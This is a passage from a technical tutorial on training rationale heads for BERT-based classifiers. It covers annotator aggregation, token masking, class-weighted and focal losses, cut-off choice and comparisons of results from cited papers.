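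Mathew and colleagues gave every token in a normal post the same target, 1 divided by the length of the post, because they were supervising attention weights, which have to add up to 1 even if no word is relevant. The outputs of a rationale head don't have to add up to 1, so its builder can set all the targets to 0, as Rehman and colleagues did for texts without hate. The other option is to skip the token loss on these texts, as Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) did in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* by applying their explanation loss only to harmful posts.

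Zeros make sense for a class defined by the absence of something, such as normal posts, which contain no hate to mark. The head then learns to mark nothing in these posts. But it can also lower its loss by recognising normal posts, so its output becomes a second prediction of the label. Zeros also make marked tokens rarer. In HateXplain, their share falls from about 23% to about 14% when normal posts are included, assuming that posts in all classes are about equally long. Skipping normal posts avoids these problems, but the head never learns how to treat them and may mark words in harmless text. The interface should then hide the rationale whenever the model predicts a class that has no rationales.

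If nobody has highlighted a negative review, the targets for its words are unknown. Setting them to zero would train the rationale head to find no reasons for the negative label. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) uses a mask to leave missing annotations out of the loss, and a rationale head can use the same method.

### Combining several annotators

Suppose three people highlight the restaurant review. The first marks "cold", "ignored" and "us". The second marks "waiter ignored us", and the third marks "food", "cold" and "ignored". No one marks the other eight words.

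| Word | Marked by | Majority target | Union target | Soft target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 1 of 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| cold | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| waiter | 1 of 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| ignored | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| us | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| the other eight | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority target keeps the words that more than half the annotators marked, the union target keeps any word that someone marked, and the soft target is the share of annotators who marked each word. The disagreement among these three annotators is typical. The overlap between two annotators is the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked. The three pairs here score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, for an average of 0.4. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports an average of 0.35 for HateXplain and 0.67 for HateBRXplain (the paper prints HateBRXplain for both figures, but the first is presumably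 for HateXplain, the English dataset, which it lists first elsewhere).

When there are two annotators, a word that only one of them marked has a share of exactly 0.5. The majority target is therefore the union of their highlights if the code keeps shares of 0.5 and above, but only the words both people marked if it keeps shares above 0.5. Some HateXplain posts have highlights from only two people, so the choice of threshold can change the training data without anyone noticing.

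Soft targets fit a rationale head well. With a target t and a predicted probability p, the cross-entropy is

−t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = t. The head therefore learns to predict what share of annotators would mark the word. The loss no longer falls to zero, since even a perfect prediction for "food" costs 0.64, so a builder can't compare loss values between soft and hard targets.

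Soft targets for attention weights must add up to 1, so Mathew and colleagues put the averaged marks through a softmax. In the restaurant review, a plain softmax would give "ignored" a target of 0.16 and each unmarked word 0.06, which hardly separates them. So they added a temperature, a number that divides every value before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.2, "ignored" gets 0.67 and each unmarked word less than 0.01. But "cold" gets only 0.13, so the sharper target also widens the gap between a word that three people marked and one that two people marked.

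Builders can also avoid merging annotations. Sarumi and colleagues give each annotator a learned vector and predict that person's label and written explanation separately. Their four annotators had each covered most of the same 500 or so items, and few projects have data like that. Whichever target a team chooses, it should store each annotator's highlights separately, since it can compute any of these targets from them later but can't recover them from a majority vote.

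### From words to tokens

Annotators highlight words, but the model processes tokens, which may be only parts of words. For example, if "lukewarm" is highlighted in "The soup was lukewarm", the tokenizer might split it into "luke" and "warm". BERT also needs a marker token at each end of the text. Texts in a batch must have equal length, so the program fills the shorter ones with padding tokens.

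| Token | Target | Counts in the token loss |
|---|---|---|
| start marker | none | no |
| The | 0 | yes |
| soup | 0 | yes |
| was | 0 | yes |
| luke | 1 | yes |
| warm | 1 | yes |
| end marker | none | no |
| padding | none | no |

Each piece takes the target of its word. The last column is the mask, mᵢ, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With ℓᵢ for the loss on token i, the token loss for the text is

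L = Σ mᵢ ℓᵢ / Σ mᵢ.

If every piece gets a copy of the target, a word split into four pieces counts four times as much as a word kept whole. To count words equally, a builder can give the target to each word's first piece and mask the rest.

Forgetting to mask padding is an easy mistake, and it doesn't crash the program. The supervised attention models for HateXplain in *Disagreeing Rationales* accept up to 128 tokens, but an average post has about 23. If a program padded every post to 128 tokens and counted the padding as correct zeros, it would average the loss over more than five times as many positions, most of them padding that is trivial to predict, so the loss would look excellent even though the head had learned very little.

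BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the film reviews average over 600 words, so truncation may remove some or all of the highlighted passages. If a review loses all its highlights this way, masking it is safer than counting it as a review without reasons. Cleaning the text after annotation can also misplace highlights. Annotation tools often store them as character positions, so deleting an emoji near the start shifts every later highlight onto the wrong letters. Printing and reading the target words for about fifty texts catches most of these errors.

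After training, the builder needs to merge the scores of word pieces back into word scores, as Qureshi and colleagues do before comparing the scores with human highlights. The merging rule can change which words are marked. If "luke" has a probability of 0.7 and "warm" 0.2, the maximum is 0.7 and the mean is 0.45, so a cut-off of 0.5 marks "lukewarm" under the maximum but not under the mean.

### What the choice of target changes

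In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Benedetta Muscato and colleagues compared models trained on different targets. They used both hate speech datasets and two existing methods, Eilertsen and colleagues' supervised attention and masked rationale prediction. Masked rationale prediction pretrains a model on masked human rationales and then trains it on the labels. They call the majority target "hard" and place three "intermediate" targets between hard and soft: the union, a random selection of tokens, and the full text.

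The table shows results for supervised attention. The overlap score (IoU-F1) counts a rationale as a match only if the words marked by both the model and the annotators make up at least half of the words marked by either. Comprehensiveness is how much removing the model's rationale lowers the predicted label's probability. The best reported settings do not include the full-text target.

| Dataset | Target | Label accuracy | Overlap score | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness |
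|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hard | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 |
| HateXplain | Union | 0.674 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| HateXplain | Random | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.380 |
| HateXplain | Soft | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.406 |
| HateBRXplain | Hard | 0.904 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.454 |
| HateBRXplain | Union | 0.897 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.259 |
| HateBRXplain | Random | 0.904 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.268 |
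| HateBRXplain | Soft | 0.909 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.388 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally do better, but the table only partly supports this. On HateXplain, hard and soft targets are close on every measure. On HateBRXplain, the hard target does clearly better on all three explanation scores, though these scores favor it because the answer key is presumably also a majority vote. On a measure that ranks words by how many annotators marked them, soft targets lead on HateXplain (0.798 against 0.753) and hard targets lead slightly on HateBRXplain (0.831 against 0.814). The soft runs also used soft labels, such as two thirds hateful and one third offensive, so the comparison changes both the labels and the rationale targets.

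The random target has the best overlap score on HateXplain, but the evidence is too weak to justify choosing it. The paper describes this target only as "tokens randomly sampled", and its appendix gives neither the number of tokens nor the pool they came from. If the pool was the words that at least one annotator had marked, the random target is a subset of the union of the annotators' marks, and a good score is no surprise. If the pool was the whole post, random words produced a better score than words people chose, which would cast doubt on the overlap score itself. The lead over the hard target is only 0.018, from a single random seed, and it disappears on HateBRXplain, where the random target scores 0.373 against 0.716. The random target also comes last of the four on the word-ranking measure on both datasets.

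The overlap score can also change sharply because it depends on a threshold. With masked rationale prediction on HateXplain, switching from the hard to the union target raised the overlap score from 0.141 to 0.495, while token F1 rose only from 0.504 to 0.534. The overlap for many rationales probably moved from just under one half to just over it.

In one example, a post attacks people who support immigration. Two annotators called it hateful and one called it offensive. The model with hard targets marked exactly the six words that at least two annotators had highlighted, and predicted "hateful". The model with soft targets marked all nine words that anyone had highlighted, and predicted "offensive". For a rationale head, soft targets seem a sensible default when annotators often disagree, and hard targets when they mostly agree. But the evidence comes from attention weights, not a separate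 head, so both are worth trying.

### Training with few highlights

Many projects can collect a few hundred highlighted texts at most. Self-training adds to this data by having a model annotate new texts. Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021), in *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, tried this with parallel heads on BERT and 100 human-annotated texts per class. A "teacher" model first learns from those texts, then predicts labels and rationales for unannotated ones. A "student" of the same design learns from these predictions, with higher-confidence predictions counting more. The student's weights then replace the teacher's, and the cycle restarts with the human-annotated texts.

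The student is also trained to predict the teacher's label from the marked words alone, to make its predictions as uncertain as possible when those words are missing, and to mark short, unbroken passages. The first goal is risky by itself because the easiest way to meet it is to mark nearly everything. In a test on film reviews, the student trained with only that goal found 93% of the highlighted tokens, but only 22% of the tokens it marked were correct.

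The table compares the full method with the same two-headed model trained on the human-annotated texts alone. All scores are F1 out of 100.

| Task | Label F1 | Rationale F1 | Rationale F1 with all human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82 to 86 | 18 to 21 | 41 |
| Sentence inference (e-SNLI) | 61 to 67 | 5 to 15 | 30 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 70 to 74 | 15 to 51 | 80 |
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 56 to 61 | 16 to 18 | 50 |
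| Clinical trial findings (Evidence Inference) | 41 to 43 | 30 to 19 | 51 |

Self-training improved the labels on every task. The rationales improved a lot on one task and a little on most, but got worse on the clinical trials. Their quality was also unstable. On fact-checking, the method scored 51 with 100 texts per class but only 39 with a quarter of the full training set. On most datasets the rationales drifted after about ten rounds as errors in the teacher's marks accumulated. Bhat and colleagues recommend stopping early based on the rationale loss on held-out texts, which requires setting aside some of the scarce human highlights. Self-training looks like a decent way to improve labels, but a head trained this way falls far short of one trained on plenty of human highlights.

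Large language models are the other inexpensive source of highlights. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, had 9,263 reports with no marked evidence. They asked three language models which sentences supported each of 18 features, such as powder at the scene or a history of opioid use, and took a majority vote. They instructed the models to copy text word for word, infer nothing, and answer "Unanswerable" when a report had no evidence. They then trained a much smaller model to pick the same sentences. Whole sentences are coarser than tokens, but Gupta and colleagues argue that experts would read the full sentence anyway.

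The three models agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.361 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was 0.497 for powder at the scene and 0.171 for misuse of prescription medicines. Experts then corrected the extracted evidence. They most often removed sentences that didn't support the feature, such as a prescription cited as proof of misuse, and they added drugs mentioned by street names. With their corrections, the small model's F1 rose from 0.602 to 0.684 overall and from zero to 0.324 for prescription medicines. Disagreement between language models therefore seems useful for deciding where experts should spend their time.

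According to the paper, none of the three models found evidence in any of 5,580 reports for a feature that experts had marked as absent. This is hard to believe, because models that disagree so often about sentences should produce some false positives. The evaluation may have covered only features that the experts had marked as present.

Rehman and colleagues checked generated highlights more directly, because they had human highlights for every text. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large to list the hateful words without any training examples. Token F1 against the human highlights ranged from 0.35 to 0.52 in Telugu, 0.39 to 0.43 in Hindi and 0.39 to 0.46 in English. In one Hindi comment about letting dogs bark, the models found the word for "dogs" but missed "bark" and an idiom for taking offence. Rehman and colleagues did not train on the generated highlights, but added those from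 Llama 3.1 to their own system's marked words at the end. All three language models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. A team should measure that on a few hundred of its own texts, marked by people, before training on tens of thousands of generated highlights. It should also keep those texts for the final test. If the test highlights come from the language model too, the rationale head's F1 measures only how well it imitates that model.

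## Weighting the token loss so that the few rationale words count

The annotator highlighted three of the thirteen words in the restaurant review. A rationale head that marks nothing is useless, but it is right about the other ten words, so its per-word accuracy is 77%. That accuracy rises as the target words get rarer. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a dataset where the model has to find the words that signal an event. Answering "no" every time is over 97.5% accurate there, and the paper reports F1 instead of accuracy.

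The token loss doesn't have quite this defect, because it scores probabilities. If a head has learned only how common highlights are, its best output is 3/13, or 0.23, for every word, with an average loss of 0.54. As it learns more, the probabilities spread out. But if 40% of annotators would highlight a word, the best output for that word is 0.4, and a cut-off of 0.5 leaves it out. A head can therefore have accurate probabilities and still produce an empty rationale.

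The usual remedy is to make errors on highlighted words cost more. With tᵢ for the target and pᵢ for the head's output, as before, the weighted loss on token i is

ℓᵢ = −w tᵢ ln pᵢ − (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ).

The number w is the positive class weight, and w = 1 gives the ordinary loss. If the head outputs 0.3 for "cold", the loss on that word is 1.2 at w = 1 and 4.0 at w = 10/3.

The value 10/3 is the inverse-frequency weight for this review, the number of unhighlighted words divided by the number of highlighted ones. The documentation for *BCEWithLogitsLoss*, the standard version of this loss in the PyTorch programming library, gives the same formula. Its example has 100 positive and 300 negative examples, so the weight is 3 and the loss acts as if there were 300 positives.

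### How the weight shifts the probabilities

Let s be the true probability that an annotator would highlight a particular word in its context. If the head outputs p for that word, the expected loss is

−w s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives w s / p = (1 − s) / (1 − p), and solving for p gives the best output:

p = w s / (w s + 1 − s).

At w = 1 this is simply p = s. At any higher weight, the best output is above the true probability.

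| True probability | Best output, w = 1 | Best output, w = 10/3 | Best output, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

A head trained with weight w and a cut-off of 0.5 marks a word when w s is greater than 1 − s, which means when the word's true probability s of being highlighted is above 1/(1 + w). For w = 10/3 this threshold is 3/13, the share of highlighted words in the review. On any dataset, a head trained with the inverse-frequency weight marks every word that is more likely than average to be highlighted. A builder who picks this weight because it "balances the classes" may not realise how low that threshold is.

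The weight also interacts with the choice of target. In the example with three annotators, only one marked "food" and only one marked "waiter". With soft targets, s is 1/3 for both words, and the best output at w = 10/3 is 0.63, so the head marks both. Any weight above 2 has this effect. A team can choose soft targets to preserve disagreement, add a large weight, and end up with something close to the union of everyone's highlights.

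The formula can be turned around to recover the true probability from the output:

s = p / (p + w(1 − p)).

Suppose the head in the running example, which gave "us" a probability of 0.62, had been trained with w = 10/3. The corrected probability would be 0.33, meaning that two out of three annotators would not mark the word. An interface that shades words by the raw output would still make "us" look like a probable reason.

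Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derive the same correction for a wider family of losses. They tried it on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which showed pneumonia, with weights equivalent to w = 1, 9 and 99. The raw outputs matched the observed pneumonia rates only at w = 1, but the correction brought the outputs at the other two weights close to those rates. They averaged the outputs of 80 networks for each image and think this helped, because single networks tend to be overconfident. A builder with one rationale head should check the corrected probabilities against held-out highlights before showing them as percentages.

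The odds of the best output, p/(1 − p), are w times the true odds, s/(1 − s). In the head's formula, σ(v · hᵢ + b), this is the same as adding ln w to b, or about 1.2 for w = 10/3. In the ideal case, then, weighting raises every word's log-odds by the same amount and leaves the words' order unchanged.

### Keeping the loss the same size

Weighting also makes the token loss larger. Suppose the head outputs 0.5 for every word, as an untrained head roughly does. Each word then has an unweighted loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and so does the average. At w = 10/3, the three highlighted words count as ten, and the average becomes

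(10 + 10) × 0.69 / 13 = 1.07.

The token loss has grown by 54%, although lambda, its weight in the joint objective, has not changed. Comparing w = 1 with w = 5 without correcting for this therefore changes both the relative weight of the rationale words and the influence of the token loss on the joint objective.

Dividing by the total weight (20 here) instead of the number of words (13) brings the average back to 0.69. Whether PyTorch does this depends on the loss function. `BCEWithLogitsLoss`, which suits a head with one output per token, divides by the number of elements and gives 1.07. `CrossEntropyLoss`, which suits a head with separate outputs for "rationale" and "not rationale", divides by the total weight and gives 0.69 if the targets are hard labels. If the targets are probabilities (soft labels), it divides by the number of tokens and gives 1.07, without any warning.

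Padding can cause a similar problem. CrossEntropyLoss can skip masked tokens, though again only with hard targets. In BCEWithLogitsLoss, giving padding tokens a weight of zero removes their loss, but the average still counts them. It is safer to get the separate token losses from either function and do the masking and division by hand.

The program can average the loss over all tokens in a training batch of texts, or average within each text first and then across texts. In a batch with the 13-word restaurant review and a 650-word film review, the restaurant review supplies only 2% of the tokens in a per-batch average. Per-text averaging gives each review half the weight, so a word in the short review counts 50 times as much as a word in the long one. Per-text averaging seems the better default when people will read one rationale at a time and a bad one on a short post matters as much as a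 bad one on a long post. It is noisier, though, because a single doubtful highlight in a four-word post can dominate a batch's loss.

Dividing by the total weight also changes the effective weight of a highlighted word, because the total depends on the highlights. If the annotator highlights "us", the total weight in the review is 20, and the error on "us" is multiplied by 3.33/20. If the annotator leaves it out, the total is 17.7, and the error is multiplied by 1/17.7. Highlighting the word therefore multiplies its effective weight by 2.9, not the 3.3 that the builder chose. The shift is smaller in a large batch, but the divisor still changes from one batch to the next. In the PyTorch forum thread *Question about weight in CrossEntropyLoss*, a user named Philipp asked whether it would make more sense to normalise across the whole dataset. For a rationale head it probably would. If r is the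 share of highlighted tokens in the training data, the average weight per token is 1 + r(w − 1), or 1.54 here. Dividing the ordinary average of the weighted errors by this constant keeps the loss at its old size, and an error on a highlighted token counts exactly w times as much as the same error on any other token.

### Missing words and extra words

With a weight above 1, the classifier misses fewer rationale words but marks more words that don't belong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022) measured for label accuracy in *What to Learn, and How*. They gave a BERT classifier trained on full texts only the words that annotators had highlighted. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 74% on MultiRC, where the task is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is true.

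They then removed words from the highlights at random, and accuracy fell quickly. Once about 40% were gone, the classifier did no better than with the full text. Adding the same number of unhighlighted words did much less harm. On MultiRC, then, missing words in a rationale hurt the classifier more than extra ones.

The other two datasets complicate this. In FEVER, the task is to decide whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim. The classifier is already right on about 90% of the full texts, so highlights can't improve accuracy much. Even among texts that it classified correctly from the highlights alone, removing only about 10% of the highlighted words lowered accuracy below the full-text level, while adding words did not. In E-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy from the highlights alone never matched accuracy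 from the full text, although adding words still helped slightly.

But when Carton and colleagues trained the classifier on highlighted words as well as full texts, the E-SNLI result reversed, and extra words hurt more than missing ones. This version was almost always right when it saw only the highlighted words, probably because the E-SNLI annotators had different instructions for each label, so the pattern of highlights reveals the label. Extra words would obscure that pattern. The case for favouring recall therefore rests mostly on MultiRC.

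For the main experiment, they trained extract-then-classify models, in which one BERT encoder marks words and a second predicts the label from the result. They tried weights of 1, 3 and 5 in the token loss, three settings of lambda, and three further changes:

- Sentence-level marking averages the scores in each sentence and marks all of it or none of it.
- Importance tags let the classifier read the whole text, with one learned vector added to marked tokens and another to unmarked ones.
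- Selective supervision skips the token loss for texts where the human highlights alone don't lead the classifier to the correct label.

This produced 72 models each for MultiRC and FEVER. E-SNLI had only 36 because its highlights are single words, so sentence-level marking makes no sense there. The table compares the best of these models with plain BERT and with a basic rationale model that has equal class weights and none of the further changes. All scores are percentages.

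| Dataset | Model | w | Label accuracy | Rationale precision | Rationale recall | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Plain BERT | none | 68.1 | none | none | none |
| MultiRC | Basic rationale model | 1 | 67.0 | 41.5 | 52.9 | 46.5 |
| MultiRC | Best model | 5 | 71.2 | 44.9 | 78.4 | 57.1 |
| FEVER | Plain BERT | none | 90.2 | none | none | none |
| FEVER | Basic rationale model | 1 | 90.7 | 61.7 | 76.7 | 68.4 |
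| FEVER | Best model | 1 | 91.5 | 83.5 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| E-SNLI | Plain BERT | none | 89.7 | none | none | none |
| E-SNLI | Basic rationale model | 1 | 87.8 | 47.7 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| E-SNLI | Best model | 3 | 90.1 | 45.5 | 86.2 | 59.6 |

The improvement over plain BERT is statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on E-SNLI. The average text and rationale lengths in the paper imply inverse-frequency weights of about 5.5 for MultiRC, 6.6 for FEVER and 2.9 for E-SNLI. The best-performing weight was the one closest to that value on MultiRC and E-SNLI, but the best model on FEVER used no extra weight.

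The best of 72 models probably looks good partly by luck, so the regression over all the models is better evidence. Each coefficient below is the estimated effect of switching on one change, in percentage points of label accuracy.

| Change | MultiRC | FEVER | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | +1.7 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Sentence-level marking | +1.5 | +0.1 | not tried |
| Importance tags | +1.2 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
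| Selective supervision | +0.4 | −0.6 | −3.2 |

Class weighting has the largest positive effect on every dataset, though the E-SNLI figure is not statistically significant. Selective supervision does not help, perhaps because it leaves fewer highlights to learn from. Carton and colleagues divide the weighted loss by the number of tokens, so raising w from 1 to 5 makes the loss of an untrained head about 62% larger on a typical MultiRC text. Some of the apparent effect of the weight may therefore come from a stronger token loss overall.

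These accuracy gains may not carry over to parallel heads. In Carton's models, the classifier takes the rationale as input. If the first encoder misses "cold", the second either can't read the word or reads it with a tag marking it as unimportant, so higher recall helps. A parallel classification head reads the whole review regardless of what the rationale head marks. The weight can then affect the label only through the shared encoder, by making the gradient from each highlighted token w times as large, and these experiments don't test that effect. All three tasks also pair a document with a question or claim. Carton and colleagues point out that sentiment is often scattered through a text, so highlights in reviews are likely to be more redundant, and missing one may matter less.

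### Focal loss

A fixed weight treats all highlighted words alike and all other words alike. But most unhighlighted words are easy. No head needs much training to learn that "the" is not a reason, yet every "the" keeps adding a little to the loss. Focal loss shrinks the contribution of words that the head already gets right. Write gᵢ for the probability that the head gives to the correct answer, which is pᵢ for a highlighted word and 1 − pᵢ for any other. The loss on the token is

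ℓᵢ = −αᵢ (1 − gᵢ)^γ ln gᵢ,

where αᵢ is α for highlighted words and 1 − α for the rest. At γ = 0, this is weighted cross-entropy with w = α/(1 − α), apart from a constant factor.

In the running example, the head gives "us" a probability of 0.62 and the first "The" 0.02. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the loss for "us" is about 24 times the loss for "The". With γ = 2 and equal class weights, it is about 8,500 times as large, so "The" has almost no effect on training.

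*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced this loss for finding objects in photographs. The paper's detector scores about 100,000 candidate boxes per image, nearly all of them background. Its average precision (a score for how well it finds and ranks objects) was at most 31.1 with ordinary class weights and 34.0 with focal loss.

In those experiments, the best α without focal loss was 0.75, equivalent to w = 3, even though background boxes can outnumber objects by a thousand to one. An α of 0.999, close to the inverse-frequency weight, gave 25.1, which is worse than the 30.2 from equal weights. So when highlights are very rare, as they are in a long discharge summary, the inverse-frequency weight can make a rationale head substantially worse. With focal loss at γ = 2, the best α fell to 0.25, which gives the rare class less weight than the common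 one. The rare class no longer needs extra weight because focal loss already reduces the contribution of easy background boxes.

Copying α = 0.25 into a rationale head would be a mistake. A derivation like the one for the weighted loss shows that the best output under focal loss exceeds 0.5 when s is greater than 1 − α. With α = 0.25, the head would mark only words that more than three quarters of annotators would highlight. This was not a problem for Lin and colleagues because their score depends on how the detector ranks boxes, not on a cut-off of 0.5.

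Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, uses focal loss to train ExpNet, a separate explainer rather than a joint rationale head. ExpNet is a network with 16 hidden units that takes attention weights from the last layer of an already trained BERT classifier and outputs a probability for each token. Mihaila sets γ to 2 and α to 0.6 and cites Lin and colleagues for both, although their best α at that γ was 0.25. With α = 0.6, the cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.4, so the weighting is moderate. If no word passes the cut-off, ExpNet marks the highest-scoring one.

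Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. Its token F1 was 0.473 on hate speech, 0.398 on film review sentences and 0.468 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, higher than all twelve post-hoc methods in the comparison. Part of that lead comes from ExpNet choosing how many words to mark in each text, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number. On the grammar task that number was 15, and several methods had a recall of 100% and a precision of about 22%, so they were apparently marking nearly every word in the sentence. The main results list random marking at 0.387 on that task, above all twelve methods, though the paper's appendix lists it at 0.259. When methods were scored only on how they ranked the words, some gradient-based ones did slightly better than ExpNet on two of the three tasks.

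The paper has no version trained with weighted cross-entropy, so it doesn't show whether focal loss was worth using. The case for focal loss also looks weaker in text than in images, because highlights make up between a tenth and a quarter of the tokens in most of the datasets discussed here, a mild imbalance by the standards of object detection.

Focal loss also distorts the probabilities, but differently from a class weight. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that with two classes and equal class weights, the output that minimises the loss is on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability, but closer to 0.5. They give a formula that reverses this shift. At γ = 2, an output of 0.70 stands for a true probability of 0.91. In their tests on images, the correction improved the probabilities on one dataset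 but made them worse on another, because the networks were already overconfident and the shift towards 0.5 had partly offset this. This problem was worse with less training data and larger networks, which are the usual conditions for a rationale head.

Lin and colleagues also set the starting value of b so that every output begins near r, the expected share of positives. Their detector failed to train with ordinary cross-entropy until they did this. For the restaurant review, the formula b = −ln((1 − r)/r) gives −1.2, so the head starts at 0.23 instead of 0.5. With the inverse-frequency weight, b should start at zero, because 0.5 is then the right starting point.

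### Preferring whole phrases

The token loss treats each word separately, so a head may mark "ignored", skip "us", and mark a stray "was" further on. A tagger with transition scores between neighbouring words, such as the conditional random field that Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues used, can fill gaps and remove stray marks. This may improve precision without any class weight. The tagger's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of marks, so it has no per-word terms to multiply by w. A builder can instead raise recall by adding a fixed amount to every word's score for "marked" before the tagger picks the best sequence.

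A preference for unbroken phrases works against short rationales, because every marked stretch has two ends, however few words it contains. Suppose a tagger uses the log-odds of the running example's probabilities as its word scores and adds 1.5 for each pair of neighbours with the same mark. Marking "cold" adds 2.75 but loses 3 by breaking two such pairs. Marking "ignored us" adds 2.80 and also loses 3. The highest-scoring sequence therefore has no marks. A real tagger learns its transition scores from the highlights, so its bonus would probably be smaller, but a contiguity penalty set by hand isn't corrected by the data in this way.

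The squared-difference penalty in CHARM has a similar bias. In the running example, the jump up to "cold" and back down adds 1.62 to the penalty, while the more gradual rise and fall across "waiter ignored us but" adds 0.78. Training would therefore most strongly discourage marking the clearest single-word reason in the review. Li and colleagues avoid this with their boundary constraint, which does not penalise short phrases as such, but its loss has its own multiplier, which also has to be tuned.

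When annotators highlighted whole sentences, the simplest answer is to mark whole sentences too, as in Carton's experiments. On FEVER, the best model that did this had a rationale F1 of 81.2, against 72.4 for the best model that didn't. On MultiRC, the scores were 57.1 and 41.6. The models in each pair may also differ in other settings. For highlights like those in the restaurant review, sentence-level marking would mark all thirteen words or none.

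### Moving the cut-off instead

If weighting ideally only adds a constant to every score, a builder can get the same marks by training without the weight w and lowering the cut-off to 1/(1 + w). *Multiclass Classification via Class-Weighted Nearest Neighbors* (2020) sets out this equivalence for two-class problems in general. In the running example, a cut-off of 3/13 marks "waiter" as well as "cold", "ignored" and "us".

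With this approach, the probabilities need no correction, and the team can change the cut-off without retraining. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that accurate probabilities let people adjust a decision rule when the consequences of errors change. If moderators say that missing a rationale word is three times as bad as marking an extra word, the cut-off should be 1/4. Another group with different priorities can use a different cut-off with the same head.

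In practice, the two methods can still produce different heads. The equivalence assumes that the head can match the true probability of every word, which a head with 769 parameters on a frozen encoder can't do. It will make some errors, and the weight affects which ones. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) shows this on a small scale, with a logistic regression whose estimated parameters changed when the rare class was weighted. If the encoder is trainable, a weight also changes the token vectors and perhaps the labels, while a cut-off applied after training changes neither. Caplin and colleagues leave open whether weighting systematically affects what a model learns or only how the model reports what it has learned.

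A third option is to mark a fixed share of each text, such as the 20% of words with the highest scores. *UNIREX* (2021) does this and describes it as the most common strategy in research on explanations. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change which words are marked. But this method marks the same share of words in a harmless post as in a hateful one, so it can't be used for any class whose texts have no rationale words.

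For some uses, only how the words rank matters, so a builder could train the ranking directly. Huang and colleagues do this for gradient-based word scores. Their loss compares each rationale word with the highest-scoring word outside the rationale and adds a penalty only when the rationale word scores lower. It needs no class weight because it has no terms for the many easy words. They did not apply the idea to a rationale head. Scores trained this way would also not be probabilities, so the builder would have to find a cut-off by experiment.

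### Signs of a bad weight

Recall divided by precision equals the number of words the head marked divided by the number the annotators highlighted, provided that recall and precision are both computed from counts over the whole test set. A ratio far below 1 suggests that the weight is too low for the chosen cut-off, and a ratio far above 1 suggests that it is too high. For each dataset, Carton and colleagues report the best model with class weights (3 or 5) and the best without them. The two models may also differ in other settings, but the pattern is clear.

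| Dataset | Class weights | Label accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Words marked per highlighted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | no | 70.8 | 66.1 | 47.4 | 55.2 | 0.72 |
| MultiRC | yes | 71.2 | 44.9 | 78.4 | 57.1 | 1.75 |
| FEVER | no | 91.5 | 83.5 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 0.95 |
| FEVER | yes | 91.5 | 73.1 | 87.3 | 79.6 | 1.19 |
| E-SNLI | no | 89.9 | 55.7 | 70.4 | 62.2 | 1.26 |
| E-SNLI | yes | 90.1 | 45.5 | 86.2 | 59.6 | 1.89 |

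On all three datasets, the weighted model has higher recall and lower precision, while F1 changes by less than three points. On MultiRC, the weighted model marks more than twice as many words as the unweighted one, a difference that users would see but that a team looking only at F1 could miss.

The restaurant review shows both kinds of failure if we take the head's probabilities from the running example as the true ones. At w = 0.5, the threshold is 0.67, and the head marks "cold" and "ignored" but misses "us". At w = 10, the threshold is 0.09, and the head marks "food", "cold", "waiter", "ignored", "us" and "easy". Recall is then 100% but precision is 50%, and the rationale for a negative label includes "easy", the review's only word of praise. In a larger dataset, too low a weight also leaves many texts with no marks, and too high a weight produces marks in classes that should have none.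 These two errors are worth counting separately. ExpNet's rule of always marking at least one word would hide the blank rationales without fixing their cause.

A builder can test whether a weight has improved the head or only moved its threshold by lowering the cut-off of the head trained with w = 1 until it marks as many words as the weighted head. If the two heads then agree equally well with held-out highlights, the weight only moved the threshold, and the unweighted head is the better choice because its probabilities need no correction for w.

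## Training the label and the rationale together

Joint training minimises a single number, the classification loss plus the token loss multiplied by lambda (λ). For a batch of N texts, let Cₙ be the classification loss on text n and Rₙ its token loss, averaged over the tokens that count. The joint objective is

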